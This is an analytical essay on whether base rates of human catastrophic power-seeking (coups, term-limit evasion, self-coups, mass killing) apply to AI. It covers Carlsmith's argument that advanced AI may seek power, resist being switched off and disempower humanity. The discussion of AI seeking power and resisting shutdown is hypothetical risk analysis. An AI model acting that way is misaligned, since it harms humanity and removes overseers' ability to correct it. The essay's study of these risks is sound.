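# Base rates of catastrophic human power-seeking and whether they apply to AI

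## Humans as planners who rarely cause catastrophe

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep control over other people or over resources they depend on. It ranges from a student running for class president to a general sending tanks to the parliament building. The term is common in writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power over humans and fear that humanity could lose control of its future as a result. This loss of control is called disempowerment, whether or not anyone dies.

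Humans make plans, hold goals for decades, and understand the uses of money, political office and armies, yet most never try to overthrow a government. Some do, and a few of those have killed millions. Writers on AI have found this record both reassuring and alarming.

### Carlsmith's three properties and six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes the AI systems that worry him by three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A program that broke into guarded computer networks more reliably than the best human hacker would have this property.

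The second is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, based on a model of the world. Someone who wants to go to New York buys a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. A thermostat keeps a room warm without making any plans.

The third property is strategic awareness, which a planner has if its model of the world is broad and accurate enough to represent the consequences of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo plans its moves in the board game Go but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

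Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070, (1) it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) building systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will scale until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance of all six holding at about 5 percent in 2021, and at more than 10 percent a year later.

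Ordinary adults have the second and third properties more or less by definition. Carlsmith models agentic planning on human thinking, and he judges strategic awareness by whether a system can answer questions about power "about as well as humans can". He allows that people plan only some of the time, and that much of what they do is closer to a reflex, like pulling a hand off a hot stove.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans, which no individual human can do. A few people match that standard, such as the best hacker, the ablest general or the most persuasive politician. Organisations can outperform any individual, and Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human actors.

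Billions of people can plan and understand power, and some of them are very capable. Almost none causes a catastrophe. If the threshold is a million deaths, so few people have directed killing on that scale that historians know most of them by name.

### Base rates and reference classes

"Almost none" is a loose way of stating a base rate. A base rate is the share of a group, called the reference class, in which an event occurs, without regard to the details of any particular case.

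Take a commuter who wonders whether her train will be late. Last month 600 trains ran on her line and 30 arrived late, so the base rate of lateness is 5 percent, and the reference class is all of last month's trains on that line. But she travels on Monday mornings. Only 20 of the 600 trains ran then, and 5 of those were late, which gives 25 percent. Both figures are correct. They answer the question for different groups, and her train belongs to both. (Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem.)

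For power-seeking, the most relevant event is a catastrophic power grab. A power grab is an attempt, successful or not, to gain or keep political control by breaking or bending the rules in force. It is catastrophic if it causes mass death or ends a population's control over its own future. The base rate could be measured among all living adults or among all heads of government since 1900, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in both groups.

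### The reassuring argument

One argument goes from the rarity of human catastrophe to the safety of AI systems:

1. Humans who plan and understand power rarely attempt a catastrophic power grab.
2. Advanced AI systems will be planners that understand power.
3. The rate found among humans applies, at least roughly, to AI systems.
4. Therefore advanced AI systems will rarely attempt a catastrophic power grab.

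The argument that humans make plans but rarely cause catastrophe usually appears as an objection to the case for worrying about AI. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems, raises it against its own position. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, it asks why all capable humans aren't dangerously power-seeking if the case for AI power-seeking is right. It grants that people differ in how hard they pursue money, status and office, that the difference does not seem to follow intelligence, and that many of the cleverest people end up studying obscure subjects in universities.

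In his 2016 Idle Words talk *Superintelligence*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued against the assumption that any intelligent agent will want to improve itself and conquer things. His counterexample was his roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. Carlsmith cites the roommate when he discusses this objection. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that women are an advanced intelligence that evolved without a conqueror's temperament.

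The most careful version of the first premise comes from a philosophy paper, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad examines the idea that power is an instrumentally convergent goal, one that helps with so many other goals that many different agents will pursue it. He distinguishes three claims that people often conflate, from weakest to strongest: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if it succeeded.

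Thorstad illustrates the gap between the first claim and the second with an example from his own life. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The gap to the third claim is wider. Most people pursue money in some form, many fewer seriously harm others to get it, and "precious few pursue global power". People hold back from seeking global power partly because they expect to fail, but Thorstad adds that most also find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. Which reason explains more of this restraint will matter a good deal when the comparison turns to AI systems that might expect to succeed.

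In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, presents it as a warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". But Amodei also criticised people who think AI will inevitably destroy humanity for treating a vague argument about incentives as proof. One online commenter defended him by pointing out that an agent can notice an incentive and decline to follow it. The commenter offered the many capable people who do so as a counterexample to the claim that the incentive must dominate in every sufficiently powerful agent. Another commenter disputed this reference class, arguing that ordinary lives are the wrong place to look and that cut-throat environments, where outsized success and failure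 are both possible, are more informative.

One brilliant but idle roommate is enough to refute the claim that every capable planner seeks great power. Concluding that AI systems will *rarely* seize power takes more evidence, because it requires knowing the human rate and showing that it also holds for AI systems. Cegłowski and the first commenter mostly use the human example as a counterexample. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of the strongest claim fail to establish it, and he does not infer a low probability for AI systems from the human figure.

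The second premise, that AI systems will also be planners, comes from people who worry about AI power-seeking. Carlsmith expects developers to build planners with strategic awareness, mainly because such systems would be so useful. In 2021 he thought existing AI systems lacked at least one of these properties. In a later essay, part of a series on getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend, he writes that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation that dangerous power-seeking would require. Someone who thinks AI systems will remain tools without goals of their own would reject the second premise and have a different reason for not worrying.

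### The alarming argument

The opposite argument starts from a much smaller group of people:

1. People who gain unchecked power often abuse it.
2. Some AI systems may gain unchecked power.
3. The rate found among humans applies, at least roughly, to AI systems.
4. Therefore AI systems that gain such power may abuse it.

80,000 Hours addresses the first premise only briefly. While explaining why most people do not seek huge amounts of power, it notes in parentheses that many humans still seek it destructively, for example dictators who launch coups or wars of aggression. Carlsmith discusses the premise at greater length and attributes people's restraint to their circumstances. They have roughly the same abilities as their peers, laws and social pressure constrain them, and many routes to power would break moral rules they care about. In different circumstances, they would behave differently.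 Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though it makes little sense for them to spend their lives trying to found a billion-dollar company. He finds human power-seeking "plenty dangerous" even with ethics, constraints and incentives in place.

The cheque example shows only that people take power when it is easy to get, not whether they then abuse it. Carlsmith comes closer to that question in the later essay. He observes that nobody asks their fellow citizens to be safe with any amount of power and any options whatever, and asks, "who among us is worthy of such trust?" Societies keep crime down partly by making it hard to get away with and partly by teaching children that it is wrong. Unchecked power removes the difficulty of getting away with it. The first premise makes a claim about how such power affects the influence of that teaching, and the claim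 needs evidence about people who have actually held it.

In the classic version of the second premise, a single AI system has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith finds this disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities escalate very quickly, but far from certain, because other AI systems nearly as strong would probably exist by then and could act as a check. He finds it harder to see how humanity avoids a looser version, in which several powerful systems could disempower humans, together or separately, if they chose to. The premise is only that some systems *may* gain such power, so the argument's conclusion is modest too, while the conclusion of the reassuring argument is about how AI systems in general will behave.

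### Two rates from one population

The first premises of the two arguments sound like rivals, but both can be true of the same people. Let *m* be the share of people who have the means for a catastrophic power grab, which is to say the resources, position and allies that give an attempt a real chance. Let *r* be the rate of attempts among those people, and *s* the rate among everyone else. The rate for the whole population is then

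*m* × *r* + (1 − *m*) × *s*.

As an invented example, if one person in a million has the means to seize power catastrophically, half of those people try, and nobody else does, the overall rate of attempts is one in two million. In a world of eight billion, that is 8,000 people with the means and 4,000 attempts. Someone who looks at the whole population will report that planners who understand power almost never try to seize it catastrophically, while someone who looks only at the 8,000 will report that half of them try. Both are correct, because they are measuring different populations.

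A low rate among people in general is therefore very weak evidence about *r*. If *m* is small enough, the overall rate stays tiny however the people with the means behave.

### The step both arguments share

The third premise is identical in both lists. It relies on transport, which means using a rate measured in one population to estimate the rate in another. More historical evidence, however good, cannot establish this premise, because the premise is about how much AI systems resemble the people in the records.

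In the main case for worry, Carlsmith argues that because power is useful for pursuing objectives, AI systems with problematic objectives will have an incentive to seek it. He says explicitly that he is not inferring this from the fact that humans seek power, and the incentive would exist even if no human had ever staged a coup. Thorstad questions whether agents will seek power just because it would be useful to them.

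Writers who discuss the human record often object to only one of the conclusions drawn from it about AI. 80,000 Hours answers the reassuring argument by saying that AI systems might far outmatch humans and would acquire their goals in an entirely different way. On the other side, Carlsmith cites Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun for the objection that human power-seeking is a product of evolution, a history AI systems will not share. Both replies rely on a difference between humans and AI systems. Such a difference also casts doubt on applying the other human rate to AI, unless someone can explain why it should affect only one of the two rates.

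## Which events and which people to count

A base rate is the number of events divided by the number of people who could have caused them. Political scientists have argued for decades about which events to call coups, and their totals still differ by a factor of about two. The choice of which people to count matters much more, because it can change the rate of catastrophe by a factor of ten million.

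### From wanting power to causing a catastrophe

Wanting power, plotting to take it, attempting to take it, succeeding and causing a catastrophe are separate events, and the rate of one can't be used as the rate of another. A colonel who wants to run his country may never do anything about it. He may sound out two other officers and pick a date, or go further and send soldiers to arrest the president. The arrest may fail. If it succeeds, he may call elections the next year or spend a decade killing his opponents.

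Nobody keeps a register of people who want power, and records of plots are unreliable. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged coup plot, and it is unclear whether they would ever have acted. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, leave plots and rumours out of their list of coups because large newspapers often miss them and governments have a motive to invent them to justify repression.

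Attempts are easier to see because somebody has to move openly against the leader, but success still needs a definition. Powell and Thyne call a coup successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By that rule, the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. The alternative was to ask whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but what they wanted is hard to know because coup leaders nearly always claim to want democracy and freedom.

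An attempt to seize power can cause a catastrophe even if it fails, though most coup attempts kill nobody. In July 1936, Spanish generals tried to overthrow the Republic but won only part of the country, and the civil war that followed killed several hundred thousand people.

### A ladder of severity

Power grabs also differ in how much control they bring and how many people die. From mildest to worst, they form a rough ladder:

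1. Overstaying a term. A president stays on after his legal term ends, or bends the constitution to get another one.
2. A coup. Soldiers or officials illegally remove the person in charge.
3. A dictatorship. One person or a small group rules for years, and nobody inside the country can easily stop them.
4. Mass killing. A ruler causes civilian deaths on a vast scale. The threshold used here is one million.
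5. Permanent control of the world. One person or group rules everyone, and nobody can ever reverse it.

Each level of severity has its own base rate. Political scientists have measured how often presidents try to stay in office when their terms end, but we can't infer much from that rate about how often rulers commit mass killing.

Rulers can take years to move from one level of power to the next. *The Rush To Personalize* (Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin) describes the case of Muammar Gaddafi, who overthrew the Libyan monarchy with other young officers in 1969. For several years he chaired a twelve-man council, and in 1974 he even gave up his last administrative duties to work on revolutionary theory. After some of his colleagues tried and failed to overthrow him in 1975, he purged the council, abolished it in 1977, and ruled largely unconstrained until 2011. Unlike the coup, Libya's change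 into a one-man dictatorship can't be dated to a particular day. This is one reason researchers have counted coups so much more carefully than what they lead to.

Two premises in Carlsmith's argument about AI contain thresholds that fit on this ladder. One is damage of more than a trillion dollars, in 2021 money. A million deaths would reach that threshold if each life were valued at a million dollars, which is much less than American regulators assume when they assess safety rules. Mass killing is therefore roughly the human counterpart, although a bloodless coup that wrecked a large economy could also do that much damage. The other threshold is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, which belongs on the top rung. No human has ever achieved this; the most powerful dictators of the twentieth century controlled parts of the world for a few decades at most before they lost wars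 or died.

Carlsmith adds up the damage from all power-seeking AI systems, whereas a human base rate usually concerns one person at a time. Even a tiny rate per person can add up to catastrophic damage if the population is large enough. Power-seeking humans did more than a trillion dollars of damage in the Second World War alone. So the human counterpart of his fourth premise, that some members of a large population will between them do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, is true, even though almost every member of that population is harmless.

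### How researchers count coups

Coups are the best-counted of all power grabs. The largest list is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, which covers the period from 1945 to early 2026. It contains 1,161 events:

- 472 realized coups, in which the plotters took power
- 408 attempted coups, in which they tried and failed
- 281 conspiracies, which the authorities stopped before anyone made an attempt

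The number of coups since 1945 is 472, 880 or 1,161, depending on whether one counts successes, attempts or plots.

Powell and Thyne counted far fewer coup attempts, 457 between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. The shorter period explains only part of the difference. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses a later version of their data, puts the total since 1950 at 491, still far below the Cline Center's 880 realized and attempted coups.

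The rest of the difference comes from definitions and standards of evidence. Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt only if it is illegal and overt, targets the sitting chief executive, and is carried out by people from the military or another elite inside the state. Each of these conditions excludes some cases. In 2008 a Thai general bluntly advised the prime minister to step down, but this was legal. In 1959 the Argentine military forced the cabinet to resign but didn't target the president, who stayed in office. In 1979 the Tanzanian army drove out the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, but it was not part of the Ugandan state.

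These conditions exclude many events that other researchers have counted as coups. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events for 1950 to 2006. Many entries lacked a day or a month, so the same coup could appear several times. Matching up the duplicates they could identify left 1,259 alleged coups to check. At least two sources agreed on the date and outcome of 377 of these, and research in newspapers and other records confirmed 73 more. They rejected the other 809, nearly two thirds. They found no evidence that 171 of the rejected events had happened. In another 167 nobody had openly challenged the leader, and 153 were fighting by rebels or insurgents. A search of news reports up to 2010 added seven new cases, which brought the total to 457. Powell and Thyne say that most of the rejected events were not mistakes, because they fitted the broader definitions that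 earlier researchers had used.

The Cline Center also has a broader definition. It records the type of actor behind each event, and rebels are among the types. The number of known coups since 1945 has gone up mainly because researchers re-examined past events. The Cline Center (2020) had 943 events for the years up to 2019, and a later version had 1,000 for the years up to 2023. Of the 161 events added since then, 66 were events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, as the Cline Center explains in the notes to its latest version, and 47 came from a review of a third dataset, Colpus.

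*Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset to separate two kinds of coup that the other lists mix together. In a regime-change coup, the plotters replace or greatly alter the group that rules the country, while in a leader-reshuffling coup, that group stays in place and removes the leader. Poverty is one of the best-established predictors of coups, but Chin and colleagues found that it predicts only the regime-change kind. A single coup rate therefore averages over events with different causes. It also counts a few generals who swap one colleague for another the same as a party that takes over the state, although the generals have taken much less power.

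The most important exclusion for the question of catastrophe is the self-coup, in which a leader already in office illegally extends his powers or his term. Powell and Thyne rejected 52 candidate events of this kind because a leader can't unseat himself. One of their examples is Khaled el-Azm, who became premier of Syria in 1962 through an ordinary vote of confidence, then quickly dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. Neither step counts as a coup, because the vote was legal and he was already premier when he dissolved parliament. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2015) also lists these "auto-coups" among events that are not coups, while the Cline Center includes them in its data as a category. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how leaders fall, but a study of what powerful people do with their power would lose the people who have the most.

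None of these lists is final. The Cline Center first recorded events in Brazil in December 2022 as an attempted coup and later reclassified them as a conspiracy. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, the day it happened, and announced that substantial revisions to their data would follow within weeks. But even if every disputed case were decided the same way, the totals would change by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the effect of changing the denominator.

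### Means, attempt and success

To cause a catastrophic power grab, a person needs the means, has to make an attempt, and has to succeed. The chance that a randomly chosen person does all of this is

P(means) × P(attempt given means) × P(success given attempt).

The first two factors come from the earlier formula: *m*, the share of people who have the means, and *r*, the rate of attempts among them. The new factor, P(success given attempt), is the share of those attempts that succeed. If one person in a million has the means, one in ten of those people tries, and half of the attempts succeed, the overall chance is one in 20 million.

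The formula leaves out people who try to seize power without the means to do it, such as a private citizen who declares himself emperor. A count of attempts might have to include them, but they can be left out of a count of successes because they have almost no chance of succeeding.

The chance of one in 20 million is so low mostly because P(means) is small, and P(means) measures opportunity rather than character. If everyone had the means and otherwise behaved the same way, the rate would be one in 20.

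That last condition is a strong one, because the three factors depend on each other. An officer who commands the only regiment in the capital is more likely to succeed than one who commands a supply depot in the provinces, and because he knows this, he is also more likely to try. Anyone who raises the chance of success in the formula should therefore usually raise the chance of an attempt as well. The factors also depend on how we define means. If we say that only people with an excellent chance of success have the means, P(means) goes down and P(success given attempt) goes up, but the overall rate doesn't change. A figure for P(attempt given means) is therefore meaningless unless we specify how good a chance of success counts as having the means.

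Coup data are a good source for P(success given attempt), which has been about one half for coups. They are much less help in estimating P(attempt given means), because a list of coups includes the officers who tried but not those who could have tried and didn't, and nobody has counted the second group.

A general who takes the presidential palace has succeeded at a coup, but he has caused a catastrophe only if mass death or lasting loss of control follows. The formula for coups must therefore also include the chance that a successful coup becomes catastrophic. That chance has been very low at the threshold of a million deaths, as the list of rulers who passed that threshold shows.

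### One numerator and three denominators

The political scientist R. J. Rummel spent years adding up how many people governments had murdered. He called these killings democide, a category that includes genocide but excludes soldiers killed in battle. For *Death by Government* (Rummel 1994) and three earlier books, he combined almost 8,200 estimates from over a thousand sources into totals for 1900 to 1987. He wanted to test the theory that democracies are inherently less violent than other governments.

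His book includes a table of the individual leaders with the highest totals. *The 20th century’s Bloodiest “Megamurderers” according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) reproduces the nine names, each with a million deaths or more:

- Joseph Stalin, over 42 million
- Mao Zedong, nearly 38 million
- Adolf Hitler, nearly 21 million
- Chiang Kai-shek, over 10 million
- Vladimir Lenin, over 4 million
- Hideki Tojo, nearly 4 million
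- Pol Pot, over 2 million
- Yahya Khan, 1.5 million
- Josip Broz Tito, over 1 million

Other estimates differ widely from Rummel's. The historian who reproduced his list was surprised to find Mao in second place, because most estimates he knew gave Mao 60 to 70 million deaths. Much of that gap probably comes from famine deaths, which Rummel tabulated separately from murder. For Stalin, the popular reference site WorldAtlas gives a lower total than Rummel does, 6 to 20 million, depending on how many deaths from famine and forced labour one blames directly on state policy.

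These disagreements about how many people died are enormous, but they hardly affect a count of leaders. Stalin and Mao pass the threshold of one million by every estimate, and only leaders near the threshold are in doubt. Rummel's total for Tito's whole regime is 1,072,000, so if it is even 8 percent too high, Tito falls below the threshold and the numerator is eight. Raising the threshold to ten million deaths has a larger effect, leaving only four leaders.

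The count also depends on whether we blame individuals or regimes for the killings. Rummel lists eleven regimes that each murdered more than a million people, plus three that he only suspects of doing so. Counting regimes would raise the numerator from nine to eleven, or to fourteen with the suspected cases. The list of individuals includes two Soviet leaders but none from Turkey, Vietnam or postwar Poland, even though each of those regimes passed the threshold.

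The list is only a proxy for a count of catastrophic power grabs. It includes rulers who killed on a vast scale once they had power, whether to keep it or for another reason, and omits people who wanted to do the same but never got the chance. Most of the nine did not come to power through the kind of coup that researchers study. Lenin led a revolution, Mao, Tito and Pol Pot won civil wars, Stalin rose through a party, and Hitler and Tojo were appointed. Yahya Khan, the general who took over Pakistan in 1969, is the closest to an ordinary coup leader. So at most one of the 227 successful coups that Powell and Thyne count between 1950 and 2010, or less than half a percent, brought a leader on Rummel's list to power.

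With the numerator fixed at nine, we can divide by three different groups.

The broadest group to count is everyone who was alive at some point between 1900 and 1987. About 1.6 billion people were alive in 1900, and roughly 8 billion more were born by 1987. That makes about 10 billion in total, which is accurate enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The standard source for counting national leaders is Archigos, a dataset by the political scientists Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza. It originally covered leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and a later version runs to the end of 2015. The copy in Miller's *archigos dataset* (2025), made for users of the statistics program R, has 3,409 rows. Each row is a spell in office, so counting rows counts leaders who returned to office more than once. For example, the documentation of peacesciencer's *archigos* shows that Lars Løkke Rasmussen,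 who was twice prime minister of Denmark, has one entry for 2009 and another for 2015.

The 3,409 rows also cover more years than Rummel's list, so the count has to exclude some of them. The *Political Leaders' Affiliation Database*, which Lennart Kaplan hosts on his website, uses the Archigos definition of a leader and lists 1,044 leaders for 1989 to 2018. Subtracting these leaves a little under 2,400 for the earlier years, and removing the leaders of the late nineteenth century lowers the number to very roughly 2,000. A looser definition of a leader would give a much larger number. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes anyone "at or near the apex of political power in a territory", and it counts colonies and cities as territories.

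Dictators are even harder to count, because someone has to judge which leaders were dictators. Archigos records how leaders entered and left office, but that isn't enough to decide. If we assume that between a quarter and a half of the 2,000 leaders were dictators, there were 500 to 1,000. It is also debatable whether Tojo belongs in the numerator, since he shared power with the rest of the Japanese leadership and had to resign in 1944.

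| Who is in the denominator | How many people | Rate, with nine in the numerator | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive at some point from 1900 to 1987 | about 10 billion | 1 in 1.1 billion | How likely a random person was to become a ruler who killed a million civilians |
| National leaders | about 2,000 | 1 in 220 | How likely someone who ran a country was to do so |
| Dictators only | 500 to 1,000 (assumed) | 1 in 110 to 1 in 55 | How likely someone who ran a country with few checks on him was to do so |

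The rate is about 5 million times higher for national leaders than for people in general, and roughly two to four times higher again for dictators, a total difference of about seven orders of magnitude. All three rates are based on the same nine men. Replacing the nine with Rummel's fourteen regimes would multiply each rate by 1.6 and leave the ratios between them unchanged. Using all 3,409 rows of Archigos gives a rate of 1 in 379 for national leaders, which makes little difference to the comparison.

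The table also gives values for the three-factor formula. If we treat running a country as having the means, P(means) is 2,000 in 10 billion, or one in 5 million, and the other two factors together come to 1 in 220. Mass killers are so rare among humans mostly because so few humans ever run a country. The reassuring argument about AI is based on the rate in the top row of the table, and the alarming argument is based on the rate in the bottom row.

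Some national leaders lack the means to kill a million of their own people. Barbados, for example, has fewer than 300,000 inhabitants. Excluding the leaders of small countries would raise the rate. But some people who never led a country, such as the commanders of large armies, had the means to seize one, and including them would lower it. Neither correction is likely to change the rate by as much as a factor of ten million, but either could matter in estimating whether the rate among powerful people is closer to 1 percent or 10 percent.

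A rate per person also ignores time in office, treating a leader who serves for one year the same as one who serves for forty. Coup researchers often divide by country-years instead, where one country-year is one country observed for one year. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* divides its 491 coups by more than 12,000 country-years and gets about 4 percent. A low annual rate can still mean a high risk over a lifetime. At a steady 4 percent a year, a country would have an even chance of at least one coup attempt within 17 years.

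But the 4 percent is an average over very different countries. Some had coups repeatedly, while others were never at much risk. If every country had run the same 4 percent risk each year, only about one in eight would have gone half a century without a coup attempt. Powell and Thyne found attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, and roughly half of the world's countries had none.

No one has ever gained permanent control of the world, the top rung of the ladder, so the upper limit on the estimated rate depends on how many people we count as having had a chance. If *n* people each had an independent chance and succeeded with probability *p*, the probability that none succeeded is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *n*. For large *n*, this falls below 5 percent when *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, which statisticians often use as an upper limit on *p*. That limit is 3 in 10 billion if we count all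 10 billion people, but 0.15 percent if we count only the 2,000 national leaders.

But neither group really had the chance. The best candidate may be Harry Truman, who was president while the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and even he probably couldn't have taken over the world. If he is the only case, *n* is 1, and the absence of takeovers is compatible with any rate up to 95 percent. If he doesn't count, *n* is 0, and we can't infer anything from that absence about how often people would take over the world if they could.

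## What people do when they have the means

A few people have the means to seize or keep control of a country. A president whose last term is ending still runs the government, and a crown prince may inherit command of an army before he is twenty. For four years after the Second World War, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs.

### Presidents whose terms run out

A term limit works a little like an experiment. A country's leader has to leave office on a date known years in advance, and the public can see whether he does. He has some chance of staying, since he appoints officials, often leads the largest party and may have picked the judges.

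Versteeg and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked at presidents' term expiry dates from 2000 to August 2018. They started with all countries whose constitution had a presidential term limit at any time after 2000, then dropped some very small countries and a few special cases, such as Bosnia and Herzegovina, which has three presidents. That left 234 expiry dates in 106 countries. For each country, they used news reports and earlier research to write a memo on whether the president tried to stay, how he tried and whether it worked.

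Each entry in the data is a date when a leader was due to leave office, so one leader can appear twice. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia was due to leave in 2006, but he got the constitution amended and won a second term. He tried again when that term ended in 2010, and the Constitutional Court stopped him. He contributes two dates, two attempts and one success. Leaders who keep trying therefore push the rate up, because a president who leaves on the first date is counted only once.

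The data exclude leaders whose terms had not yet ended, however obvious their plans. China abolished its presidential term limit in March 2018 and Xi Jinping is still in office, but he is missing from the data because his second term ran until 2023.

The hardest decision was what to count as an attempt. A formal step, such as a constitutional amendment bill or a court case, always counts. When there was none, Versteeg and colleagues asked whether the president had taken concrete steps to stay and whether the proposal had caused serious unrest. They counted Frederick Chiluba's effort in Zambia as a failed attempt. His supporters harassed his opponents and drafted a bill, but he abandoned it the day before it was due in parliament because he feared defeat. They did not count Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who later admitted that he had wanted to stay but had done nothing about it because he knew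 he would fail.

By these rules there were 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded. In 40 of the 60, the leader or his allies tried to amend the constitution, and 25 of those attempts succeeded. Five leaders brought in a new constitution and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, and all five succeeded. Six asked the courts to interpret the limit away (five succeeded), six tried to rule through a successor they could control (two succeeded), and three delayed elections (all succeeded). None simply ignored the constitution. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power in a democratic election.

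Versteeg and colleagues report that at least a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, or about half excluding the world's strongest democracies. But 60 attempts out of 234 scheduled end dates is only 26 percent. A third would fit a smaller group of about 180, presumably the presidents who were still in office when the date arrived. Six of the attempts were meant to benefit a past or future president rather than the one in office, and without them the rate is 23 percent of all dates.

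Studies of other periods and regions found similar rates. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) counted 352 leaders since 1875 who had served until their limit. Of these, 89 (25 percent) tried to stay longer, and 71 succeeded. McKie's *Comparative Continuismo* counted 207 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who had reached the end of their terms since the wave of democratisation in the late twentieth century, and 30 percent of them had tried to get round the limit. The published version, whose abstract appears in the blog post *Abolishing Term Limits* (2019), covers 221 presidents and gives the same rate. Many of the same presidents appear in all these counts, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

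A rate of 25 to 30 percent probably misses some attempts, because a leader who lost office for trying to stay can be counted as having left early. Ginsburg and colleagues started with 644 leaders who were subject to a term limit, and 292 of them left before reaching it. Most of the 292 lost elections, but 94 left by irregular means such as a coup. The 292 include Manuel Zelaya of Honduras, who was arrested by soldiers and flown out of the country in 2009 because he had pushed for a referendum that might have opened the way to another term.

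### What the presidents who left would have done

About 70 percent of presidents leave office on time, but not all of them do so out of restraint. Some surely wanted to go, while others, like Rawlings, wanted to stay and saw that they couldn't.

Presidents seem to judge their chances well. In Versteeg and colleagues' data, all 16 amendments to abolish term limits passed, while 11 of the 15 amendments to add just one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because the most powerful presidents ask for the most, while weaker ones ask for less and often don't get even that. It seems unlikely that parliaments and voters preferred the bigger demand.

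McKie found the same pattern in elections. They were least competitive in countries where presidents succeeded in staying in office, most competitive where presidents didn't try, and in between where they tried and failed. Most of those who failed had therefore misjudged a close case rather than attempted something hopeless.

The rate of attempts is about a quarter if holding office is enough to count as having the means. It is higher if we also require weak courts and a compliant parliament. Excluding the strongest democracies partly applies this stricter definition, and the rate there is one half. Nobody has measured the rate among presidents who were nearly certain to succeed.

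Staying on is also a mild offence compared with a coup or a massacre. Ginsburg and colleagues found that leaders who amended the constitution to stay on typically gained about four more years. Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil and Carlos Menem of Argentina each won a second term that way and later handed over to the opposition, though Menem first tried for a third term. Voters sometimes want the leader to stay, and an amendment that follows the rules may do little harm. But leaders who replaced the constitution typically stayed six extra years, and those who suspended it stayed ten. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus also amended his country's constitution, but he turned a democracy into a dictatorship and has now ruled for 32 years.

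More recent cases come from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, July 2026) counts at least 36 countries whose current leader had changed the rules on term limits or benefited from a change. More than 85 percent of the presidents seeking to extend their time in office governed countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free". In 2025, presidents in six countries, including El Salvador and Djibouti, removed obstacles to staying in office. But the count of 36 covers only current leaders, and calculating a rate of attempts would also require counting the presidents who left without trying to stay. It also omits most of those who tried and failed, such as Macky Sall of Senegal, who tried to delay the election of February 2024 until the Constitutional Council blocked him.

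### Leaders who overthrow their own governments

A self-coup is more serious because the leader breaks the law, often by shutting down the parliament or courts that could stop him. The standard coup data leave out self-coups, so several researchers have built their own lists.

Three counts of self-coups give totals of 46, 110 and 147, and most of the difference comes from definitions. John Chin and Joe Wright, who work on the Colpus coup dataset, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that they had recorded 46 self-coups since 1945 by democratically elected leaders. They require an illegal act, so they exclude Evo Morales, who escaped Bolivia's term limits in 2017 with the courts' approval. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, lists 110 attempts from 1945 to 2024, but includes only leaders who refused to hand over power when their time was up, not those who seized new powers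 in the middle of a term. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight existing datasets with new research and verified 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, defined as any sudden, illegal power grab by a sitting leader against the institutions that check him.

There were just over 1,000 national leaders between 1989 and 2018, so we can guess that there were about 2,000 from 1950 to 2022. Goldsmith's count then works out to one attempted self-coup for every 14 leaders, or about 7 percent. The share of leaders who attempted one is a little lower, because some tried more than once.

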